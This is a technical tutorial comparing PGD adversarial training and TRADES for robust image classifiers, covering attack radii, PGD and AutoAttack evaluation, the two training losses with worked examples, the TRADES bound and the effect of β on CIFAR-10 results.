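# PGD adversarial training and TRADES: choosing the radius, tuning both equally and comparing the results

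## What the two methods defend against and how success is measured

PGD adversarial training and TRADES are the two standard ways to train an image classifier that keeps much of its accuracy when an attacker changes the input slightly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues proposed PGD adversarial training, or PGD-AT, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Zhang, Xing and colleagues proposed TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). Both methods attack the network during training and use the attacked images to train it. They differ in the loss, which is the quantity that training minimizes. The PGD-AT loss measures error on the attacked images only, while the TRADES loss measures error on the clean images and adds a penalty whenever the attack changes the prediction.

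### Adversarial examples and the radius

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits them with first observing the phenomenon empirically. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to a wrong class of their choosing, and they succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied. In one demonstration, a network classified a set of unrelated photographs all as "ostrich" after changes that are hard to see.

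The direction of the change matters far more than its size. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise until the digits were hardly readable, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes roughly sixteen times smaller brought accuracy to zero. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this with arithmetic. If a unit in the network multiplies $n$ inputs by weights of average magnitude $m$ and adds the results, an attacker who moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight magnitude of 0.01 and a change of 0.03 per input, the sum moves by about 0.9, whereas random changes of the same size mostly cancel.

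Let $x$ be an image that the classifier correctly labels as $y$. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, count $x'$ as adversarial if the classifier's top class for $x'$ is not $y$, the distance from $x$ to $x'$ is at most $\epsilon$, and every value in $x'$ is in the permitted range for images. The limit $\epsilon$ is the radius.

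Two distances dominate the literature. If $\delta = x' - x$ is the list of changes, then

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an L∞ limit of $\epsilon$ lets an attacker change every value in the image at once, each by up to $\epsilon$. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the list of changes, so under an L2 limit, a large change to one value reduces how much the others can change.

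Digital images usually store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. An L∞ radius of 8/255, about 0.0314, therefore lets an attacker change each value by up to eight steps on the original scale, so a red value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128. Some papers, including that of Zhang and colleagues, write 0.031, which is 7.9 steps. For L2 the usual radius is 0.5, or in some papers 128/255. On an image with 3,072 color values, this lets an attacker change a single value by half its range or every value by about 2.3 steps. Changing all 3,072 values by the full 8 steps would give an L2 length of 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit, so robust accuracy under one norm is a poor guide to robust accuracy under the other.

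Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, fixed both radii for their public leaderboard of robust classifiers. They followed earlier papers, which had chosen the radii so that no allowed change should alter an image's true label. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues, however, that the standard attack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors can identify the altered images.

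### Projected gradient descent

Attackers can't try every allowed image, because with up to 17 whole-number options for each of 3,072 values, there are up to $17^{3072}$ of them. They use the gradient of the loss instead, which shows whether the loss would rise or fall if each value in the image increased slightly, and how steeply. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, so a high loss means the network is close to misclassifying the image or already does.

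Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a repeated search of this kind. (It climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be the better word, but the name has stuck.) In the notation of Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, each step updates the change $\delta$ by

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{proj}\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell(f(x+\delta^{(k)}),y)\big)\Big),$$

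where $f$ is the network, $\ell$ the loss and $\alpha$ the step size. The search starts at a random point within the radius. It then moves every value by exactly $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of the gradient, whose steepness plays no part. If the move has carried any value beyond the radius, the projection brings it back to the limit. The search repeats this for a fixed number of steps.

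For example, suppose a made-up image has two gray pixels, with values 100 and 200. The radius is 8 and the step size is 2, both on the 0 to 255 scale, and the random start changes the pixels by +5 and −3.

| Step | Gradient signs | Change before projection | Change after projection | Resulting image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | (+5, −3) | (105, 197) |
| 1 | (+, −) | (+7, −5) | (+7, −5) | (107, 195) |
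| 2 | (+, −) | (+9, −7) | (+8, −7) | (108, 193) |
| 3 | (+, −) | (+10, −9) | (+8, −8) | (108, 192) |
| 4 | (+, +) | (+10, −6) | (+8, −6) | (108, 194) |

In step 4 the gradient for the second pixel has changed sign, which means the loss peaks somewhere between −7 and −8. With a fixed step of 2, the attack cannot reach that peak and will alternate between −6 and −8. An attack that took a single step of 8 from the original image would have ended at (108, 192).

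For L2, the projection scales all the changes down together when their length exceeds the radius. If the radius were 10 and a step led to (+9, −12), whose length is 15, the projection would shrink both numbers by a third, to (+6, −8). L2 attacks also usually divide the gradient by its length instead of taking signs.

Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of size 2 at radius 8 and tested with 20 steps. Gowal and colleagues trained with 10 steps of the same size and saw no significant gain from using more. TRADES also uses 10 steps, but starts from the clean image plus a tiny amount of random noise, because its penalty has zero gradient at the clean image. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, which makes adversarial training slow. According to Zhang and colleagues, it typically takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

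The loss has many separate peaks, so a local search could easily end on a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The searches ended at different points but with very similar loss values and no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

### Clean and robust accuracy

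Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack at the stated radius. Strictly, an image should count as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every allowed change, including no change, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

Nobody can compute that strict figure for a network of useful size. Even for networks with a single layer the problem is NP-hard, as Croce and colleagues note, meaning that no efficient general method is known or expected. What researchers report is the share of images on which a particular attack failed. Each success of an attack is proof: there is the altered image, and the model gets it wrong. A failure proves nothing, because a better search might have succeeded. The reported number is therefore an upper bound on the true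 robust accuracy, and a weak attack gives a loose one. (Certification methods work from the other side and give lower bounds, often far below the truth.)

Mądry and colleagues tested one model with several attacks, and its robust accuracy varied by about ten points. The model, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. It scored 56.1% under a single-step attack, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The effect is smaller in recent models. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) reports 70.28% for one network under an attack on cross-entropy and 67.29% under an attack that uses a different loss and needs more computation. Differences between training methods are often no larger than that, so two robust accuracies are comparable only if the attack was equally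 strong on both models.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, with all settings fixed in advance, so that every defense faces the same strong test. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. In the leaderboard's version, each attack runs only on the images where all earlier attacks failed.

APGD-CE is PGD on cross-entropy with an automatic step size, which starts at twice the radius. At preset checkpoints, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point found so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best value has stopped improving. This stops the bouncing in the two-pixel example.

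Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search on another loss. Cross-entropy has a weakness: when a network is extremely confident, its gradient can shrink to zero in computer arithmetic, and PGD has nothing to follow (a case of gradient masking). Multiplying all of a network's raw class scores by a large constant produces that confidence without changing a single decision. The difference of logits ratio, or DLR, removes the scale. With $z$ for the raw scores, $y$ for the true class and $\pi_1, \pi_3$ for the classes with the highest and third-highest scores, its basic form is

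$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

The targeted form aims at one wrong class at a time and has a slightly different denominator. AutoAttack targets the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which covers every wrong class in a ten-class problem.

Targeted FAB instead looks for the smallest change that causes an error, again for nine target classes. Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and keeps those that help the attack, so it still works where gradients are misleading.

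Croce and Hein ran these attacks on a CIFAR-10 model from each of the two original papers and got the following robust accuracies, in percent.

| Test | PGD-AT model (8/255) | TRADES model (0.031) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 87.14 | 84.92 |
| Originally reported | 47.04 | 56.43 |
| APGD-CE | 44.75 | 55.28 |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 44.28 | 53.10 |
| Targeted FAB | 44.75 | 53.45 |
| Square Attack | 53.10 | 59.43 |
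| AutoAttack (all four) | 44.04 | 53.08 |

Both models score about three points lower than originally reported. That is a mild drop, since 13 of the 49 deterministic models in the study lost more than ten. The conjecture about PGD holds up fairly well here too. Most of the PGD-AT model's drop appears once PGD on cross-entropy uses a better step size, whereas most of the TRADES model's drop appears only when the attack switches to DLR. A comparison using APGD-CE alone would therefore put TRADES 10.5 points ahead, against 9.0 under the full set of attacks. This covers only one model per method, at very slightly different radii, but it is a reason to distrust comparisons that rely on cross-entropy attacks.

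### CIFAR-10 and the networks

Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, which gives the 3,072 values mentioned above. One percentage point of test accuracy is 100 images.

Three networks recur, all of them residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. The smallest, ResNet-18, has 18 layers. The other two, WRN-28-10 and WRN-34-10, are wide residual networks, which Zagoruyko and Komodakis introduced in *Wide Residual Networks* (2016). In their notation, WRN-n-k has $n$ layers and is $k$ times as wide as the original design. The blocks come in three equal groups, and *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion* (2019) gives the depth as six times the number of blocks per group, plus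 four, so WRN-28-10 has four blocks per group and WRN-34-10 has five. WRN-28-10 has 36.5 million parameters.

With standard training, WRN-28-10 classifies about 96% of clean test images correctly. Gowal and colleagues trained the same architecture with PGD-AT at 8/255 and got 85% clean and 51% robust accuracy, so adversarial training at this radius lowered clean accuracy by roughly eleven points, and the model still failed on nearly half the images under attack. Robust accuracy also depends on the size of the network. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, TRADES reached 50.6% robust accuracy on ResNet-18 and 56.6% on WRN-34-10 under 20-step PGD, with nearly the same penalty weight. Comparing one method's ResNet-18 result with the other's WRN-34-10 result would therefore mostly compare networks.

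### From single-step training to TRADES

Training on adversarial examples is as old as the term. Szegedy and colleagues already mixed them into the training set, but their search was too slow for wide use. Goodfellow and colleagues made it cheap with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size $\epsilon$ from the clean image:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x),y)).$$

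"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used a training loss that gave equal weight to the clean image and the FGSM image. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.25, this training reduced the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

That test used the same attack as the training, so it missed a failure that Mądry and colleagues found. At large radii, networks that they trained on FGSM examples learned to handle those examples but had no robustness against PGD. They proposed first stating the goal, which is to find the network weights that minimize the average loss at the worst allowed change to each image, and then choosing the attack. This is the min-max formulation, with an inner search for the worst change and an outer search for the weights. PGD-AT approximates the inner search with PGD and trains on the resulting images.

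Zhang and colleagues objected that this objective does not capture the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. TRADES separates the two aims and uses an adjustable weight, β, to set the penalty for predictions that change under perturbation. Their entry based on TRADES won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which received about 2,000 submissions. On CIFAR-10, under 20-step PGD, they reported 56.61% robust accuracy for TRADES with β = 6 and 47.04% for PGD-AT, though the clean accuracy of TRADES was 2.4 points lower. With β = 1, TRADES had higher robust accuracy by 2.1 points and higher clean accuracy by 1.3 points. The clean accuracy they list for PGD-AT, 87.30%, matches what Mądry and colleagues had published for their own network. The 9.57-point gap in robust accuracy is therefore probably between a new TRADES model and one that another group had trained earlier, and the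 two may have differed in more than the loss.

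## The two training losses, step by step

PGD-AT and TRADES use different losses both in the PGD attack and in the weight update that follows it. These losses are built from cross-entropy and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

A classifier ends with one raw score per class. The softmax function turns the scores $z$ into probabilities by taking $e^{z_i}$ for each class and dividing by the total. For two lists of probabilities $p$ and $q$ over the same classes,

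$$\mathrm{CE}(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

In both formulas, $p$ is the reference and $q$ is the prediction compared with it. A label is also a list of probabilities, with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. When $p$ is a label, cross-entropy reduces to $-\ln q_y$, where $y$ is the correct class.

KL divergence is cross-entropy minus $\mathrm{CE}(p,p)$, the entropy of $p$. It is zero when the two lists agree and positive otherwise. Cross-entropy is positive even for identical lists, unless $p$ puts all its weight on one class.

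Suppose a three-class network predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for a clean image with label 1, and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) after an attack. The divergence from clean to attacked, with the clean prediction as the reference, is

$$0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.4} + 0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.1} \approx 0.392 - 0.183 + 0 \approx 0.208.$$

In the other direction, from attacked to clean, it is 0.234.

### A PGD-AT step

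Mądry and colleagues want weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \mathrm{CE}\big(y, f_\theta(x')\big)\Big],$$

where $f_\theta(x')$ is the list of predicted probabilities. One training step goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of labeled images and move each one to a random point within the radius.
2. Run PGD to raise $\mathrm{CE}(y, f_\theta(x'))$, and call the resulting image $\hat{x}$.
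3. Run the network on the attacked images, average the loss $\mathrm{CE}(y, f_\theta(\hat{x})) = -\ln f_\theta(\hat{x})_y$ over the batch, and move the weights a small step against its gradient.

Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times per batch, since each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

Changing the weights would also change the attacked image that PGD finds. The third step leaves out this effect and treats the perturbation as a constant, as Gowal and colleagues note. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization, justifies this under certain conditions. If the inner search has found the exact maximum, the gradient computed with that image held fixed gives a direction for the weights that lowers the worst-case loss.

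The theorem requires a continuously differentiable function and exact maxima, but common network components such as ReLU units and max-pooling are not differentiable everywhere, and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge both problems and rely instead on experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The min-max objective provides a guarantee if the inner problem can be solved exactly. A worst-case loss below ln 2, about 0.693, means that the correct class keeps a probability above one half under every allowed change, so no allowed change can fool the network. PGD gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a PGD loss below ln 2 does not guarantee this.

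### A TRADES step

TRADES uses the loss

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(y, f_\theta(x)\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\hat{x})\big), \qquad \hat{x} \approx \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big).$$

1. Take a batch of labeled images, compute the clean predictions, and add a tiny amount of noise to each image.
2. Run PGD to raise the KL divergence from the clean prediction to the attacked one.
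3. Run the network on both the clean and the attacked images, average the full loss, and update the weights.

The gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ with respect to the scores behind $q$ is $q - p$. This is zero at the clean image, where $q = p$, so TRADES adds a little noise to the image before the first gradient step.

The TRADES attack searches for the largest change in the prediction, whether or not that change leads to an error, so it doesn't use the label. Zhang and colleagues point out that the penalty can therefore use unlabeled images too.

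| | PGD-AT | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| The attack maximizes | cross-entropy between label and attacked prediction | KL divergence between clean and attacked predictions |
| The weight update minimizes | the same cross-entropy | clean cross-entropy plus β times the same divergence |
| Forward passes in memory at the update | 1 (attacked) | 2 (clean and attacked) |
| Forward passes in total, with 10 attack steps | 11 | 13 |

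To compute a gradient, a program must keep the intermediate results of each forward pass until the backward pass has used them. During the attack, it can discard them after every step, so both methods need only one set at a time. TRADES needs two sets at the weight update, which roughly doubles the memory used for intermediate results at the same batch size.

The total of 13 assumes that the program computes the clean prediction once and reuses it throughout the attack. Torchattacks, a library of attacks for PyTorch, does this in its KL-based version of PGD. The code in *Different behavior of auto grad on PyTorch1.0 and >=1.1*, a forum question about a TRADES-style attack, instead recomputes the clean prediction at every step, which would bring the total to 22.

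Switching a program from ordinary training to TRADES takes little work, because Zhang, Yu and colleagues provide a loss function that runs the attack internally. Their instructions replace the single line that computes cross-entropy with a call to this function. The two formulas have also stayed stable, and *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) still describes PGD-AT by the min-max problem above and TRADES by a KL penalty between the clean and adversarial outputs.

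### The direction of the KL term

Papers differ in how they order the two predictions in the divergence. *Robust Local Features for Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training* (Song, He and colleagues, 2019) puts the clean prediction first in both the attack and the weight update, while Gowal and colleagues put the attacked prediction first.

The original paper is less definite than either about which prediction is the reference. Its general formula has the penalty $\mathcal{L}(f(X), f(X'))/\lambda$, with the clean prediction first, but Zhang and colleagues add that the two can be swapped. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is cross-entropy rather than KL, and the order of its arguments doesn't identify the reference, because the formula's first term has the prediction before the label.

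The clean prediction must be the reference, because Zhang and colleagues also say that the clean image is a global minimum of the penalty. With cross-entropy, this holds in general only if the clean prediction is the reference. If the attacked prediction were the reference, making it more confident in the class that the clean prediction favors could lower the penalty further.

The official code, Torchattacks and the forum code also compute the KL divergence from the clean to the attacked probabilities. Torchattacks and the forum code pass the attacked log-probabilities to PyTorch's KL function first and the clean probabilities second, and PyTorch treats the second argument as the reference.

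The direction of the divergence makes little difference for mild attacks, as the values of 0.208 and 0.234 suggest. It matters more when an attack pushes the probability of a class that the clean prediction favored close to zero. If the attacked prediction were (0.01, 0.89, 0.10), the divergence would be 2.68 from clean to attacked and 1.29 from attacked to clean. Two implementations that use the same β but different directions can therefore penalize the same failure very differently.

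### Two inputs worked through

Input A is the image from the first example. Input B also has label 1, but the network misclassifies it, and the attack does not change the prediction.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prediction | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) |
| Attacked prediction | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) |
| Clean cross-entropy | 0.357 | 1.204 |
| KL from clean to attacked | 0.208 | 0 |
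| PGD-AT loss | 0.916 | 1.204 |
| TRADES loss, β = 6 | 1.61 | 1.204 |

For input A, the PGD-AT loss is −ln 0.4, and the TRADES loss is 0.357 + 6 × 0.208. For input B, the TRADES penalty is zero, so both losses equal −ln 0.3. For simplicity, the table uses the same attacked prediction for both methods, although their attacks would usually find different images.

The gradients of a loss with respect to the raw scores help show how training will change the network, which is hard to tell from the size of the loss. A negative gradient means that the weight update pushes the score up. The gradients for input A are as follows.

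| Score | PGD-AT, attacked image | TRADES, attacked image | TRADES, clean image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 (correct) | −0.60 | −1.80 | +1.17 |
| Class 2 | +0.50 | +1.80 | −1.15 |
| Class 3 | +0.10 | 0 | −0.03 |

The PGD-AT column is the attacked prediction minus the label, (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) − (1, 0, 0), so PGD-AT would keep pushing the attacked prediction until it reached the label. The TRADES column is the attacked prediction minus the clean one, multiplied by six, or 6 × [(0.4, 0.5, 0.1) − (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)]. This pull would stop once the attacked prediction matched the clean one, even though the clean prediction gives the correct class a probability of only 70%.

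The last column is less intuitive because the published algorithm differentiates the penalty through both predictions, so the clean prediction moves as well. Clean cross-entropy alone would raise the clean score for class 1, with a gradient of −0.30, but at β = 6 the penalty adds +1.47, which makes the total gradient positive and lowers the score. TRADES therefore pulls the clean prediction for this image away from its label and towards the attacked prediction. The same happens for this image at any β above about 1.2.

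A clean image and its attacked version are nearly identical, so a change to the weights will often move their scores in the same direction. If both moved by the same amount, the two TRADES gradients for class 1 would add to −0.63, close to PGD-AT's −0.60, and the correct class's score would still rise. Even so, the pull on the clean scores gives a concrete reason why clean accuracy falls as β rises.

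Input B is the reverse case. Both methods have the gradient (−0.70, 0.60, 0.10), but PGD-AT applies it at the attacked image and TRADES applies it at the clean one. TRADES applies no gradient at the attacked image because the prediction there already agrees with the clean prediction, even though both are wrong. Under TRADES, the attacked prediction can improve only because the model uses the same weights for both images.

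TRADES can penalize a change that corrects an error. If its attack changed the model's output for input B to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the model would classify the image correctly, but the penalty would add 1.25 to the loss. PGD-AT's attack would be unlikely to end at such an image, because it maximizes PGD-AT's loss, which is only 0.51 there.

A method can use different losses for the attack and the weight update, and Gowal and colleagues also trained networks with each method using the other's attack.

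### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang and colleagues derive TRADES for two classes. The label $Y$ is −1 or +1, the network gives a single score $f(X)$, and the sign of the score is the prediction. A prediction is wrong when $f(X)Y \le 0$. They define three error rates:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} &= \Pr[f(X)Y \le 0],\\
\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} &= \Pr[\text{some } X' \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } X \text{ has } f(X')Y \le 0],\\
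\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}} &= \Pr[f(X)Y > 0 \text{ and } X \text{ lies within } \epsilon \text{ of the decision boundary}].
\end{aligned}
$$

An image fails under attack if the network already gets it wrong, or if the network gets it right but the boundary is close enough to cross. No image falls under both descriptions, so

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}.$$

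The same split works with ten classes and is useful for reading published results. The PGD-AT model that Croce and Hein tested with AutoAttack misclassified 12.86% of clean images (its natural error) and at least another 43.10% only under attack (its boundary error). The TRADES model had a higher natural error, 15.08%, but a much lower boundary error, at least 31.84%.

Zhang and colleagues construct a small example to show that the two errors can conflict. Points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches every $\epsilon$. A classifier that gets every label right has a natural error of zero, but every point lies within $\epsilon$ of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers +1 has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is also 50%.

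This example proves that a trade-off can exist, but its true label changes within the radius. The usual image radii are meant to be small enough to prevent that, so the example is not evidence that the same trade-off is unavoidable on CIFAR-10.

### The bound

Gradient descent can't minimize an error rate, because a count of mistakes is flat almost everywhere and changes only in jumps. A surrogate loss $\phi$ replaces the count with a function smooth enough for gradient descent. Examples are the hinge loss $\max(1-\alpha, 0)$ and the logistic loss $\log_2(1+e^{-\alpha})$, where $\alpha = f(X)Y$.

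The theory requires $\phi$ to be classification-calibrated. This means that when one label is more likely than the other for an input, the lowest expected loss among scores that do not favor the more likely label is strictly higher than the lowest expected loss among all scores. Without this condition, the score with the lowest expected loss could give the wrong class.

Let $\mathcal{R}_\phi(f)$ be the average of $\phi(f(X)Y)$, and let a star mark the lowest value that any classifier can achieve. For any calibrated, non-negative $\phi$ with $\phi(0) \ge 1$, any data distribution, any measurable $f$ and any $\lambda > 0$, the main theorem states

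$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\epsilon} \phi\big(f(X')f(X)/\lambda\big).$$

The function $\psi$ depends on $\phi$ and converts excess surrogate loss into excess natural error. For the hinge loss, $\psi(\theta) = \theta$, so the conversion leaves the value unchanged.

The proof splits robust error into natural and boundary error, and an earlier result on calibrated losses bounds the natural part. For the boundary part, the proof first drops the condition that the clean prediction is correct, which can only make the probability larger. This leaves the probability that some allowed change flips the sign of the score, making $f(X')f(X)$ negative. Dividing this product by a positive $\lambda$ doesn't affect its sign. Finally, the proof replaces the 0-or-1 count of flips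 with $\phi$.

That last replacement requires $\phi$ to be at least 1 for every negative input. The theorem states this condition only at zero, but the example losses in the paper all rise as their input falls, so they are also at least 1 for negative inputs.

A companion theorem shows that no better bound of this form can hold for all distributions and classifiers, provided that $\phi$ approaches zero for large positive inputs. The proof uses a two-point distribution and a suitably small $\lambda$. This is a worst-case result, so the bound may be loose for photographs.

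Zhang and colleagues also tested the bound on real data by training a small network with the hinge loss to distinguish the digits 1 and 3 in MNIST, at radius 0.1. The two sides of the inequality differed by 0.006 to 0.007, which they describe as very small. But robust accuracy was about 99.4%, so the robust error was itself only 0.006 to 0.007, and the bound was roughly twice that.

### From the theorem to the loss in use

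The theorem suggests minimizing $\phi(f(X)Y)$ plus the worst-case $\phi(f(X)f(X')/\lambda)$. Several changes separate this from the loss that people train with.

Zhang and colleagues drop $\psi^{-1}$ for simplicity and rely on $\lambda$ to compensate. For more than two classes, they replace $\phi$ with a multi-class calibrated loss such as cross-entropy, an extension they call a heuristic. The two-class formula divides the input of $\phi$ by $\lambda$, but the multi-class formula divides the whole penalty by $\lambda$, which is not equivalent for the usual losses. The code uses KL divergence, which is cross-entropy minus the entropy of the clean prediction.

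That subtraction invalidates a step of the proof. Suppose a two-class network predicts (0.51, 0.49) for a clean image and (0.49, 0.51) under attack. The predicted class has changed, so the image should count as a full error. Cross-entropy between the two predictions is 0.694, or just over 1 with logarithms to base 2, as the proof requires. The KL divergence is 0.0008, and even β = 6 only raises the penalty to 0.005. Clean cross-entropy is 0.67, so the total loss is still high, but the penalty alone no longer bounds the boundary error.

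KL does have the advantage of being zero when the prediction doesn't change. A cross-entropy penalty would still be positive if that prediction were uncertain, which would push the network towards confident answers whether or not they were right.

Even for two classes and a loss that the theorem covers, the bound leaves several things open:

- It needs the true worst case within the radius. PGD may miss it, and the penalty in training can then be lower than the one in the theorem.
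- It concerns the average over the whole data distribution, whereas training sees a finite sample. Zhang and colleagues leave the extension to finite samples to later work.
- It doesn't promise a small robust error, since the right-hand side may be large, nor that gradient descent will find weights that make it small.

It also does not show that TRADES is better than PGD-AT. Zhang and colleagues accept that PGD-AT's objective is also an upper bound on robust error, but argue that it might not be tight in complex problems. Which bound is tighter depends on the scores and $\lambda$.

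Suppose the loss is the hinge loss and some classifier could fit the data perfectly. A correctly classified image has a score of 0.5 in favor of its label, and 0.4 under the worst change, so its true robust error is zero. The PGD-AT bound is 0.6, while the TRADES bound is 1.3 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.5 at $\lambda = 0.1$. The theory motivates the shape of the TRADES loss, but only experiments can show whether it trains better networks.

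### What β controls

The trade-off weight β is $1/\lambda$ in the multi-class formula. At β = 0 the penalty disappears, and TRADES becomes ordinary training on clean images. As β grows, the loss gives more weight to keeping predictions unchanged under attack and less to getting them right.

No value of β turns TRADES into PGD-AT. For input A the two losses are equal at β ≈ 2.7, but they still push the predictions towards different targets, and for another image they would be equal at a different β.

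Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β, at radius 0.031, and attacked the networks with 20-step PGD. Eight of the results, in percent, were:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

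The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy gets steadily worse with each increase. Going from 0.1 to 1 raises robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 4. Going from 1 to 5 raises robust accuracy by only 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by more than 5. In the last step, from 4 to 5, clean accuracy falls three times as much as robust accuracy rises. On MNIST, at radius 0.1, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the whole range while robust accuracy rose by 4.6 points, probably because the task is easier.

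Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method is not very sensitive to this setting and recommend values from 1 to 10. But robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied by 6 points within that range, enough to change the outcome of many comparisons between methods.

If β grew without limit, only the penalty would matter. A network can reduce the penalty to zero by making the same prediction for every image, even if that prediction is useless. In the example with alternating labels, Zhang and colleagues note that the solution tends to the classifier that always outputs +1.

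Readers also need to check how a paper defines the weight. Song and colleagues multiply the penalty by λ = 6, so their λ is β. In the original paper, β = 1/λ, so λ = 6 would mean β ≈ 0.17. The table suggests that a ResNet-18 trained with that β would have a robust accuracy between 27% and 38%, instead of about 50%.

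## Choosing the radius

Anyone who trains a robust classifier has to choose two radii. The target radius limits the attacks used to evaluate the finished model. It is part of the task, so 50% robust accuracy at 8/255 is a better result than 50% at 4/255. The training radius limits the adversarial examples in the training loss. It is a hyperparameter, like the learning rate, and its best value may be above or below the target radius. Many papers use one value for both and call each ε, which makes the distinction easy to overlook.

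### Where the usual target radii come from

On MNIST, the best-known L∞ radius is 0.3, which Mądry and colleagues used to train their model. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used 0.25. Zhang and colleagues used 0.1 in the MNIST experiments described above, and *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) also lists 0.1 as the typical value.

The CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 also comes from Mądry and colleagues. Rounding it to 0.031 makes little difference in research attacks, which usually use fractional pixel values, but an attacker who had to save the result as an ordinary image file could change each value by only seven whole steps instead of eight. In *Subspace Adversarial Training*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2021) treat 8/255 for L∞ and 128/255 for L2 as the typical settings.

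On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the usual L∞ radius is 4/255. Yang and colleagues give 0.005, about 1.3/255, for a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, so a radius described as "typical" needs checking here too.

Researchers keep using these radii largely because they make results comparable. A model tested only at 6/255 can't be compared directly with models tested at 8/255. That is a good reason to report results at the standard radius, but it doesn't show that 8/255 reflects what any real attacker would do. Someone concerned with a different threat can also report results at a radius that fits it, since attacking a trained model at a second radius requires no retraining.

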